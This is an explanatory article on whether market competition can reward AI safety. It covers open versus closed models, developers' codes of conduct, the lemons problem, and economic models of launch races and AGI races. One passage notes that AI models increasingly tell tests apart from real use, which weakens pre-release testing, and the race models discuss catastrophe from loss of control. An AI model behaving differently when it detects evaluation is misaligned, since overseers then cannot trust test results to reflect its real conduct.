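# Open and Closed AI Developers: Can Market Competition Reward Safety?

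## Open and closed AI, and when buyers can reward safety

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, compete for customers much as other software companies do. Some customers are individuals choosing a chatbot, and others are businesses choosing a model to build into their products. The models differ in price and ability, and their developers differ in two ways that bear on safety. Some developers publish their models for anyone to run and change, while others keep control and sell access. Developers also follow different codes of conduct, which are the rules they publish for their models and themselves.

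A customer who cares about safety could choose on either ground. If enough did, careful firms would grow and their rivals would have a commercial reason to copy them, which is a race to the top. In a race to the bottom, each firm cuts back on safety because its rivals do or might. Which race a market produces depends a good deal on what buyers can see and on who gets hurt when a product goes wrong.

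### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers to requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else has to use it through someone who has a copy.

A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Customers reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets one program send requests to another. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and correct a fault for every user at once.

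The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where others can download, run and alter them, but usually withholds the training data. A current example is Kimi K3, a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, that a hosting site can take a model down, but nobody can recall the copies people have already saved.

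An open-source model comes with more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few large models meet this definition. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, comes with its weights, data and code.

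People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. A July 2026 explainer in the Indian newspaper Business Standard gave the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba as examples. Both firms release weights but not everything an outsider would need to recreate the model. Meta's Llama models are another example, since their licence restricts what users may do and Meta did not publish the training code. People use the term loosely partly because, in ordinary software, the published source code is most of what there is to inspect. Companies also have a commercial reason to use the label, since it attracts customers and staff, and critics call its misuse "openwashing". A buyer who downloads an open-weight model can test it as thoroughly as they like and still not know what went into it.

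Real firms also do not divide neatly into open and closed. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models with no restrictions, and some developers offer models at several levels. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps its leading models closed but released two open-weight models in August 2025.

### What a code of conduct contains

A developer's code of conduct is usually several documents. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, its usage policies set out what customers may do with them, and its Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities. The industry calls this last kind of document a safety framework, a developer's written promise of what it will test and what safeguards it will apply as its models reach stated levels of danger.

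OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the rules for behaviour into hard rules and defaults. No user can override a hard rule, so the model should refuse to help build a bomb however the user phrases the request. A default holds until someone asks for something else. The model should not be abusive by default, but it should give a comic roasting to a user who asks for one. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly switches off the default against swearing. The Spec also has extra safeguards for users under 18. OpenAI says in it that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

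Two firms could easily write such rules differently, and users would notice within minutes. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan, and a reply that opens with ethical questions counts as a violation. Another developer might want the model to raise those questions first. Its customers would get a more cautious assistant, which some might find tiresome. Firms may also differ on whether an assistant should be neutral by default in political arguments.

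Safety frameworks also differ, in ways that nobody could discover by chatting with the products. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026, OpenAI covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, while the chipmaker Nvidia also included persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Companies also attached different duties to the same term. Meta promised not to release a model at a risk level it labelled "high", whereas OpenAI's "high" level called for safeguards and security controls. Customers directly experience a company's code mostly through the product's manners and refusals. To learn how the company deals with the gravest dangers, they would have to look up its framework and take it on trust.

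Even the visible part requires some trust. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, because training lags behind new rules, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. It publishes tests of how closely they comply. A code of conduct is best read as a statement of aims, and its value depends on how closely the firm meets them.

### Three kinds of harm

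Buyer harm falls on the customer who chose the product. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a customer comparing published scores would not have seen the problem.

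Third-party harm, which economists call an externality, falls on people who did not choose the product. If a customer uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a real person without her consent, the customer gets what he wanted, but the person harmed has no subscription she could cancel to punish the company.

The third kind is catastrophe on the scale of a whole society. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A deliberate epidemic would reach the developer's customers along with everybody else, but they have little selfish reason to shop carefully because one person's subscription barely changes that person's own risk. For a buyer, a catastrophe is therefore much like third-party harm. Customers also tend to learn about safety from bad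 experiences, then leave and warn others, but an engineered epidemic would do too much damage for society to rely on that process.

### Six conditions

A market rewards safety when a firm that makes its product safer gains enough from extra sales or a higher price to cover the cost of the added safety. This requires six conditions to hold, at least roughly.

1. Buyers care about safety. Some of them have to want a safer product enough to give something up for it, whether money, speed or the pleasure of an assistant that always agrees. Concern that never alters a purchase gives a firm no commercial reason to act.

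2. Buyers can observe safety. They need to be able to tell a safer product from a less safe one before they pay, or soon afterwards. Where they cannot, safety is a hidden quality, and a firm that invests in it looks the same as a firm that merely claims to.

3. Buyers bear the harm. When a faulty product hurts its own user, self-interest is enough to make the user choose carefully. When it hurts somebody else, the choice rests on the buyer's conscience or on a law that sends the bill back to the buyer or the seller.

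4. Buyers can switch. Changing provider takes money and work, and it can mean losing stored data or familiar habits; together these make up the switching cost. If that cost exceeds what a customer would gain from a safer product, or if no suitable alternative exists, an unhappy customer stays.

5. Someone can hold the seller to its promise. Most safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company that wrote its own rules can usually rewrite them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note that no standard outside audit of the frameworks exists.

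6. An unsafe rival cannot simply undercut. Testing and safeguards cost money and delay releases, and a less cautious competitor can use the difference to charge less or to launch first. The safer firm survives only if its customers value safety at more than the saving, or if every competitor has to meet the same minimum.

The conditions overlap, and strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Two simple examples with prices show how much it can compensate. In the first, buyers cannot observe safety, and in the second they can observe it but do not bear the harm.

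### When buyers cannot see quality

The classic account of hidden quality is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars have to sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the cars left on the market are mostly lemons.

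The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Suppose one firm sells a safe assistant and another sells a careless one. If buyers could tell them apart, they would value the safe one at 30 dollars a month and the careless one at only 15, because they would expect to suffer from its mistakes. The safe assistant costs 24 dollars a month to supply and the careless one costs 10. The surplus, which is a product's value to its buyer minus the cost of supplying it, is therefore 6 dollars a month for the safe assistant and 5 for the careless one. The price determines how buyer and seller divide that surplus.

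If buyers can tell the two apart, the safe firm narrowly wins. The careless firm can't cut its price below $10, which leaves its customer $5 better off. The safe firm can charge $24.50, cover its costs and leave the customer $5.50 better off.

Now suppose that buyers cannot tell which assistants are safe, and expect half of those on sale to be. An assistant is then worth the average of 30 and 15 to them, so they will pay at most 22.50. The safe firm would lose 1.50 on every subscription at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers soon realise that only careless assistants remain, and then pay no more than 15. Nobody can buy the safe product, even though every buyer would have preferred it at a price its maker could accept.

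More optimism among buyers would not help for long. They would pay 24 dollars if they believed that at least 60 per cent of assistants were safe. But at that price a safe firm makes no profit, while a careless one makes 14 dollars a month from each customer, so even a well-meaning firm would have a constant incentive to cut corners. Akerlof argued more generally that when buyers judge by average quality, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, and the seller who provided it gets very little.

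The outcome is worse in his own mathematical version. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average at 1.5 times *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so no cars sell.

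AI fits Akerlof's model imperfectly. His sellers know the quality of their cars, whereas AI developers know only partly how safe their products are. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which has made testing before release less reliable. Shared ignorance is in one way a milder problem, because in Akerlof's model, if buyer and seller make the same guess about each car, trade goes ahead at a price that reflects the guess. But a developer that cannot confirm that its product is safer is unlikely to persuade customers to pay for the extra safety.

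In theory, a safe firm can set itself apart by announcing that it is safe, provided customers can check the claim and disclosure is free. The best firm publishes its results, the next best follows so that customers don't mistake it for a worse one, and eventually only the worst firms stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that real sellers often disrupt this process by publishing only their flattering results, and AI developers have many benchmarks to choose from.

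Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on the buyers' side of such a market. Over ten rounds, participants worked through three tasks, one of which was detecting fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Participants who had no information about the systems used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and improved little with experience. A second group saw each system's accuracy but not a score for the quality of its data. Even this partial information helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. A last group saw both scores and avoided the lemons, but delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and did around 20 per cent worse than if they had always delegated.

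This is decent evidence that a simple, honest label improves choices, and that a fuller label does not eliminate people's reluctance to rely on a good product. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the scores measured whether a system got the answer right. The researchers also fixed the share of lemons, so the experiment could not show whether good sellers would have left the market.

Akerlof thought that markets often develop their own remedies. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less from that brand, and a licence certifies a minimum level of skill. Each remedy depends on other conditions in the list. A guarantee is worth little unless someone can enforce it, and customers can't punish a brand if they cannot switch or never find out that the product was bad. Checking also costs money. In the assistant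 example, the safe product adds only 1 dollar of surplus over the careless one, so a certificate that cost more than 1 dollar per customer per month would outweigh that gain.

### When outsiders pay

In a variation of this example, both assistants are worth 30 dollars a month to the buyer. The careless one does the buyer no harm but does 20 dollars of damage a month to third parties. The costs of supply stay the same.

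| Dollars per customer per month | First case: safe | First case: careless | Second case: safe | Second case: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost to supply | 24 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Gain shared by buyer and seller | 6 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Damage to outsiders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total surplus | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Even if these buyers had perfect information, including every test result and a full account of who gets hurt and how badly, they would still choose the careless assistant if they considered only their own interest, because it does the same job for them and its maker can charge up to 14 dollars less. This outcome is worse overall, even though nobody has made a mistake or lied, because the careless assistant creates no surplus when everyone is counted, while the safe one creates 6 dollars.

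Information alone can repair the first failure but not the second. In the first case, a trustworthy safety rating would let the safe firm find its customers. In the second, buyers would learn from the rating about a cost that they do not pay. The price has to include that cost. For example, if the law charged the careless firm more than 14 dollars per customer for the damage, the safe firm would become the cheaper supplier and win even selfish buyers.

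Concern for strangers could also lead buyers to choose the safe assistant, but only if they counted a dollar of harm to a stranger as at least 70 cents of harm to themselves (14 divided by 20). Many buyers would have to feel this way. A careful customer who can see quality is protected from harm that falls on buyers, whatever other customers do. But when the harm falls on outsiders and only half of the customers switch on principle, the outsiders still suffer half of the damage.

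## What economic models say about competition and safety

The two price examples treated safety as a fixed feature of each product. Real developers keep deciding how long to test, how much to spend on safety and when to launch, all while watching their rivals. Several economists modelled these decisions in 2025 and 2026 and disagreed about whether competition makes AI safer, mostly because they made different assumptions about who pays when a system goes wrong and how much a firm gains by being first.

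The models use game theory. Each firm does what is best for itself given what the others do, and the economist looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every firm, so firms can end up in a race to the bottom that none of them wanted.

### When to launch

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) asks when a firm will launch a system that may be unsafe. It begins with a single firm and two periods. The firm can launch immediately, or it can use the first period for beta testing (trials before general release) and launch in the second. Testing never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only some of the time.

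Launching a system reveals whether it is safe. If it is, the firm makes a profit and its customers get a consumer surplus, which is what the system is worth to them beyond the price they pay. If it is unsafe, it causes an accident, and the firm is liable for only part of the harm. The firm then withdraws the system, which stops the harm.

The firm leaves two things out of its sums. It ignores the harm beyond its own liability, which makes it too eager to launch, and it ignores the surplus its customers enjoy, which makes it too cautious. Choi and colleagues show that the two errors cancel exactly when

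(social harm − liability) / liability = consumer surplus / profit

Suppose a safe system brings a profit of 10 million dollars and a consumer surplus of 20 million, and the firm would owe 5 million after an accident. The right-hand side is 2, so the firm's interests match society's if an accident does 15 million dollars of harm. In a one-off decision, the firm gains by launching if the chance that the system is unsafe is below two thirds. The threshold for society is also two thirds, because a safe system brings 30 million dollars of total benefit and an accident does 15 million of harm.

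If an accident would do 50 million dollars of harm, the left-hand side is 9 and the firm deploys too readily. The highest chance of an unsafe system that society should accept falls to 37.5 per cent, but the firm still accepts a chance of up to two thirds because nothing has changed for the firm.

Raising the liability to about 16.7 million dollars would make the two match again. Raising it to the full 50 million would make the firm too cautious. It would pay for all of the harm but collect only a third of the benefit, so it would refuse to launch at any risk above about 17 per cent. To set the right liability, a court or legislature would have to estimate the harm from a kind of accident that may never have happened.

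A firm may launch a system even when it expects to lose money at first, because a launch tests safety better than the laboratory does, though it exposes the public to the risk. With a liability of 5 million and a 70 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, the firm expects to lose half a million dollars in the first period if it launches at once. If its laboratory test would miss half of all unsafe systems, it still launches at once, because it expects to make 2.5 million over the two periods (counting both equally), against 1.25 million if it tests and waits. If the test missed only one unsafe system in ten, the firm would wait.

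### A rival and the first-mover advantage

Choi and colleagues then give the firm an identical rival. The two firms decide at the same time whether to launch in the first period, and if both sell, they split the market equally. But a firm that launches a safe system one period before its rival gains a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

Choi and colleagues suggest several sources of advantage for a leading AI developer. Users' prompts and corrections help it improve its model, which attracts more users. It can use its better model to write code for the next one, and customers who have built their work around its assistant face switching costs. The advantage from user data may be weaker than it sounds. Choi and colleagues cite economists who argue that such data helps little where rivals can get similar data or where a model soon stops learning from more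 of it.

To see what the advantage does, suppose that testing is perfect, so that nobody learns anything extra by launching early. The profit, the liability of 5 million and the 70 per cent risk stay as before, and a leader keeps 90 per cent of the market. A firm that launches alone still expects to lose half a million in the first period. What it gets in return is a possible lead. The lead only matters if both systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise the two firms never compete in the second period. Its expected value is

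chance that both are safe × (leader's share − ½) × profit

If the flaws in the two systems are unrelated, both are safe 9 per cent of the time and the lead is worth 360,000 dollars. That does not cover the expected loss, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait. If it expects the rival to launch, it will launch too. The two firms would then share the market and therefore the expected loss, which comes to 250,000 dollars each, and each would prefer this to being left behind. There are thus two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both launch. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to FOMO, the fear of missing out.

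Now suppose that the two systems share every flaw, so that either both are safe or neither is. Both are safe 30 per cent of the time, the lead is worth 1.2 million dollars, and each firm launches regardless of what it expects the other to do. Since both launch, neither gets the lead, and together they are half a million dollars worse off than if both had waited. Shared flaws are quite likely in AI, because developers adapt many systems from a small number of underlying models.

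The argument doesn't require a risk as high as 70 per cent. A firm that would owe 100 million dollars after an accident expects to lose 1 million by launching at a 10 per cent risk. If the flaws are unrelated and the leader's share is only 65 per cent, the lead is worth about 1.2 million, so both firms launch early.

### When firms wait too long

Developers in the same model can make the opposite mistake. If a rival's system shares the flaws of a developer's own and testing is unreliable, the developer's cheapest way to find out whether its system is safe is to let the rival launch first.

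Suppose the two systems share every flaw, the risk is 76 per cent, a test catches three unsafe systems in four, and a leader keeps only 60 per cent of the market. If one firm launches and the other watches, they expect to earn $1 million between them, but the launcher gets only about $40,000 and the watcher gets $960,000. If both test and wait, each expects about $370,000. So neither firm launches first, and together they expect to earn about a quarter less than if one had.

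Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning less entry than would maximize the firms' joint profit. When an accident would do very large harm and the two periods count about equally, society is better off if neither firm launches early, so the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public. For anyone concerned with catastrophe, the race to the bottom is the more worrying of the two errors.

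The type of error depends partly on the risk. The model's main version assumes that liability equals profit and that firms avoid a race if they can both see that waiting is better. A race to the bottom then occurs only if the chance of an unsafe system is below two thirds and the first-mover advantage is large enough. As the risk rises, insufficient entry replaces the race to the bottom. Above about 73 per cent, no firm launches early, with or without a rival. Competition therefore does harm at more moderate risks, where a launch is unwise but has a realistic chance of success.

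The model is of limited use for understanding buyers because it assumes that firms don't spend money on safety and that customers don't choose between firms on price or quality. A safe firm does gain commercially, but only after its rival's system fails in public and the rival has to leave the market.

The other simplification is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. Closed developers can more or less do this, but a developer that has put a model's weights online cannot, so the harm from a mistake lasts. Choi and colleagues note that when a firm cannot withdraw a system, what it learns from an early launch loses its value to the firm, which removes one reason to launch early.

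Choi and colleagues nevertheless favour public support for open-weight models, because cheaper alternatives to closed systems would weaken the first-mover advantage. By their own reasoning, this support could make a race to the bottom more likely if more companies built on the same few open-weight models, because their products would share more flaws. They also recommend wider access to computing power and data for academic researchers, partly to encourage more varied approaches, and direct regulation where neither measure is enough.

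### Spending on safety in a supply chain

Much of the AI that people use comes to them through a company other than its developer. A travel agency, for example, might pay a developer for access to a language model and use it to build a customer chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one provider and at least two competing client firms.

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each client then bargains with it over the access fee. Next, each client decides whether to add its own safety training, perhaps using records of its customers' questions. Finally, the clients compete by choosing how much to sell.

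A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/*n*^β

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety data behind the client's version of the model, and *a* is what the cost would be if the model were perfectly trained. The second part is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, such as a chatbot giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The client bears this cost through lost reputation or fines, and β measures how quickly training reduces it.

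With *a* at 5 cents, *b* at 4 cents and β at one half, a client with one batch of safety data has a cost of 9 cents per chatbot enquiry. Four batches bring this down to 7 cents, 16 batches to 6 cents and 100 batches to 5.4 cents. Each further improvement takes much more data than the last, so at some point a firm stops adding data.

Competing clients spend more on safety than a cartel of clients would. A client that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs, so it can sell more, and it takes some of those sales from its rivals. The client counts the sales it takes as a gain, but for the industry they are just a transfer. If the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that two competing clients have about 21 per cent more safety data behind their systems than would maximise industry profit. With five clients, the figure is about 76 per cent. Both figures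 assume that the clients still do some of the training themselves.

This is the clearest case in the literature of competition pushing firms towards safety, but the comparison is with what a cartel would choose, and that choice falls as the market gets more crowded. Each of five competing clients sells less than each of two would, so it has less to gain from a lower cost. On the same formulas, it ends up with about 22 per cent less safety data behind its system. More rivals can therefore mean less safety even while every firm spends more on it than a cartel would choose. The trend reverses only when there are so many clients that the provider finds it worthwhile to do all the safety training itself.

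Whether the clients spend "too much" also depends on what Tsoy counts. Industry profit leaves out customers. A second measure, which he calls market welfare, adds what consumers gain from the product, and in crowded markets with similar products the clients' spending exceeds the best level on that measure too. But neither measure directly counts the harm that accidents do to consumers, so someone who took the chatbot's bad advice might well consider the extra spending worthwhile.

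The provider's safety data suits each client less well than the client's own, but it helps all of them at once, so one round of training can replace many. However, the provider has to recover its spending through fees, and each client bargains to keep part of the benefit. Suppose the clients pay by subscription, each gain is split evenly between provider and client, and a hundred batches of the provider's data are worth ten of a client's own. As long as the clients still do some training themselves, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The clients would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each bargains separately and none has a reason to pay for the benefit to the others.

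Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules help in this setting. A regulator's standard for the clients' finished products has no effect if it is below what the market already delivers. A higher standard makes the clients add data and never leads the provider to cut back. If the regulator sets the standard for the provider instead, the clients reduce their own training, but never by enough to lower the total. But if a rule is very strict, clients may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

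By contrast, in an earlier model of one provider and one client, which Tsoy attributes to Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety rule could lower total spending. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues used a simpler cost function and did not directly model competition between clients or bargaining over fees. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator has.

The main limit on Tsoy's result is that his model excludes catastrophic risk. He deals with frequent, smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training, and he assumes that clients bear the losses. This covers a chatbot that insults customers, but not one that helps somebody make a biological weapon, because that damage would fall mostly on outsiders and far exceed any client's ability to pay. His main model also has only one provider, so his result does not directly support the idea that rivalry between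 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes their models safer.

### Racing for a single prize

The models relevant to catastrophic risk describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) sets out the best known of these models.

In the Chicago model, competing firms each choose how to divide limited resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. The first firm to reach AGI wins a very large prize. A firm that puts more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that destroys everyone's prospects, but it moves more slowly and is less likely to win.

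Adding firms makes this race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same. A firm that slows down for safety also protects its rivals, but it alone becomes less likely to win. The more rivals it has, the more likely it is that one of them will finish first. So as the field grows, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the industry finishes sooner, with a higher risk of doom.

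A firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, although the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner.

An invented example shows why. Let the prize be worth 100 and let doom cost each firm 300, whether or not it took part. If the chance of doom is *p*, the value of AGI to the firm that builds it is

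(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 300

which is positive as long as *p* is below 25 per cent. Suppose that with three firms the risk is 20 per cent. Success is then worth 20 to the winner. With six firms the risk is 30 per cent and success is worth minus 20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI at all.

But a firm cannot choose that by withdrawing. If it leaves, the other five carry on, and it faces an expected loss of 90 with no chance of the prize. If it stays, it has a one-in-six chance of a prize worth 70 in expectation, which reduces its expected loss to about 78. This ignores the small effect of one firm's withdrawal on the overall risk. Firms would keep racing "because other firms are racing," Dziuda says in a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

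The critical number also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but in a market with few firms it can lower the risk of doom, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. In a crowded market it raises the risk. Limiting computing power might therefore make a crowded market safer but a market with few firms more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case for combining fewer competitors with more generous resources, and they find that a cautious publicly funded project could sometimes help. These conclusions challenge the hope that a wide choice of developers will let customers reward safety.

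*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes much the same trap as a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Its conclusions about liability are more hopeful. It argues that ordinary accidents and extinction would both come from the same failure to control the system. A leading firm that would have to pay for an accident it cannot rule out therefore has a reason to hold back, which also lowers the chance of extinction, after which nobody could collect damages.

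Adding competitors can also reduce the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by a co-author of the Chicago model, describes players who compete by taking part in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but each additional player makes the group less reckless, probably because a larger field gives each player a smaller chance of the prize and so less reason to risk a catastrophe that might kill them all. The Chicago model also assumes a shared catastrophe, but the two models differ on whether more competitors make the outcome safer, and nobody knows which kind of danger AI presents.

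### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two reasons labs race. The first is an externality, because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the contest, because a lab that slows down may lose the lead. Gan models three labs passing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field.

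At full speed, the labs take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that a common rule fixed the share of computing power that every lab spent on making its models more capable. At the share best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. If the race continued but every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, up from 5 per cent, the risk would still be about 54 per cent.

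In the model, a lab waits another month only if doing so removes enough danger. A lab that bore all of the danger and had no reason to hurry except impatience would require a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month on Gan's measure. With three labs, each bears a third of the danger and so requires three times the reduction, or 0.75 per cent. At the racing speed, another month would remove 8.3 per cent, yet the labs still refuse to wait. Impatience and the externality account for only 0.75 per cent, so the contest must account for the rest.

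These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose the strength of the contest that would make labs race that fast. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90 per cent in the main case. Gan also leaves customers out of the labs' final payoff, so the model cannot show what would happen if buyers rewarded the slowest lab.

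The two race models treat restraint by a single firm with different emphasis. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the Chicago paper finds that a firm which convincingly commits to moving slowly and safely should lead its rivals to slow down too, sometimes to everyone's benefit. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partially, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Gan adds that rivals could respond differently if the prizes were different, and might not slow down at all. The Chicago paper also suggests that firms have a commercial reason to ask for regulation, because a rule for everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

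### Newcomers and openness

Most of these economic models start with a fixed set of firms, but new developers keep arriving. Tsoy describes a 2025 model by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which a provider can enter the market only if its language model is safe enough compared with the others. The safety requirement is stricter for a well-known company, which has a reputation to lose if its language model behaves unsafely. A newcomer faces less of this pressure and can put more effort into performance.

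Careless companies face more public disapproval when they are better known, so the firms that customers watch most closely may lose ground to firms that hardly anyone watches. This makes entry easier, which is good for buyers who want lower prices and more choice, but it can also help unsafe rivals undercut safe ones. A newcomer's advantage should shrink as it grows, though it could cause serious harm before then. Jagadeesan and colleagues studied barriers to entry, so their model does not show how much established firms would keep spending on safety.

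Openness could also end the race between labs. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capability. All labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. This also removes the externality, because each lab's research moves every lab forward and the lab faces the full danger it has added. In the model, labs slow to exactly the pace a common rule would have set, even though no one imposes such a rule.

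The openness in this result is far from what open developers practice today. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some of their research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. An open-weight release shares a finished model but not necessarily the methods behind it, so a developer can publish one model while keeping its lead on the next. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, and the analysis leaves out people who download an AI model to misuse it. Openness could plausibly weaken the race and still increase the risk of misuse.

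### Which assumptions decide the answer

Competition seems to help safety most when firms sell an ordinary product, bear the losses from its faults and can win customers by reducing those faults. It seems to harm safety most when firms compete for a single large prize and a disaster caused by any one of them would hurt them all. The AI industry combines both situations. A developer's everyday errors roughly fit the case of Tsoy's clients, while its work on ever more capable models is closer to the Chicago race. The same company can therefore be under pressure to reduce everyday errors and to take greater risks in developing more capable models.

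| What the model assumes about | Competition helps safety, or does less damage, if | Competition hurts safety if | Where the assumption matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for accidents | The firm selling the system pays, through fines or lost reputation | Most of the harm falls on others, or on all firms alike | Tsoy; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| What firms compete for | Sales of a product that safety makes cheaper to supply | A single prize for the first to arrive | Tsoy; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
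| The first-mover advantage | Late arrivals can catch up | The leader keeps most of the market | Choi and colleagues |
| Flaws in rival systems | They are mostly unrelated | They are mostly shared, and testing is good enough that firms learn little from a rival's launch | Choi and colleagues |
| Additional competitors | They make everyone more wary of an unknown threshold | They lead each firm to move resources from safety to speed | Polborn; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
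| Newcomers | Customers hold them to the same standard as established firms | They face less pressure over their reputation | Jagadeesan and colleagues |
| Research findings | Every lab publishes at once, so none can get ahead | Each lab keeps its findings and its lead | Gan |

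## The 2026 dispute over open weights: outside inspection or control by the developer

In Gan's model, openness could end the race between labs because no lab would have a lead to protect. Openness became a political issue in the summer of 2026, when people argued over the more immediate question of whether the American government should restrict open-weight models. The argument matters to buyers because choosing between an open-weight and a closed model also means choosing between outside inspection and control by the developer.

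### The letter and its signatories

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set off the dispute. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was already weighing sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

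Twenty-five companies and other organisations responded on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia and Microsoft both published. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for wider access to computing power, datasets and testing tools. They defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response to this risk.

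The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the data company Palantir, the French developer Mistral and the Firefox developer Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The list grew so fast that news reports give very different totals. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Apple and Anthropic are not among them, and Axios describes Anthropic as the only leading AI lab that declined to sign.

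Most signatories stood to gain from what they asked for. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it benefits when thousands of firms run their own. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power for whichever model a customer prefers. Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing them. Software companies such as Box and ServiceNow build on other firms' models and want them to be cheap, as do the startups that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in.

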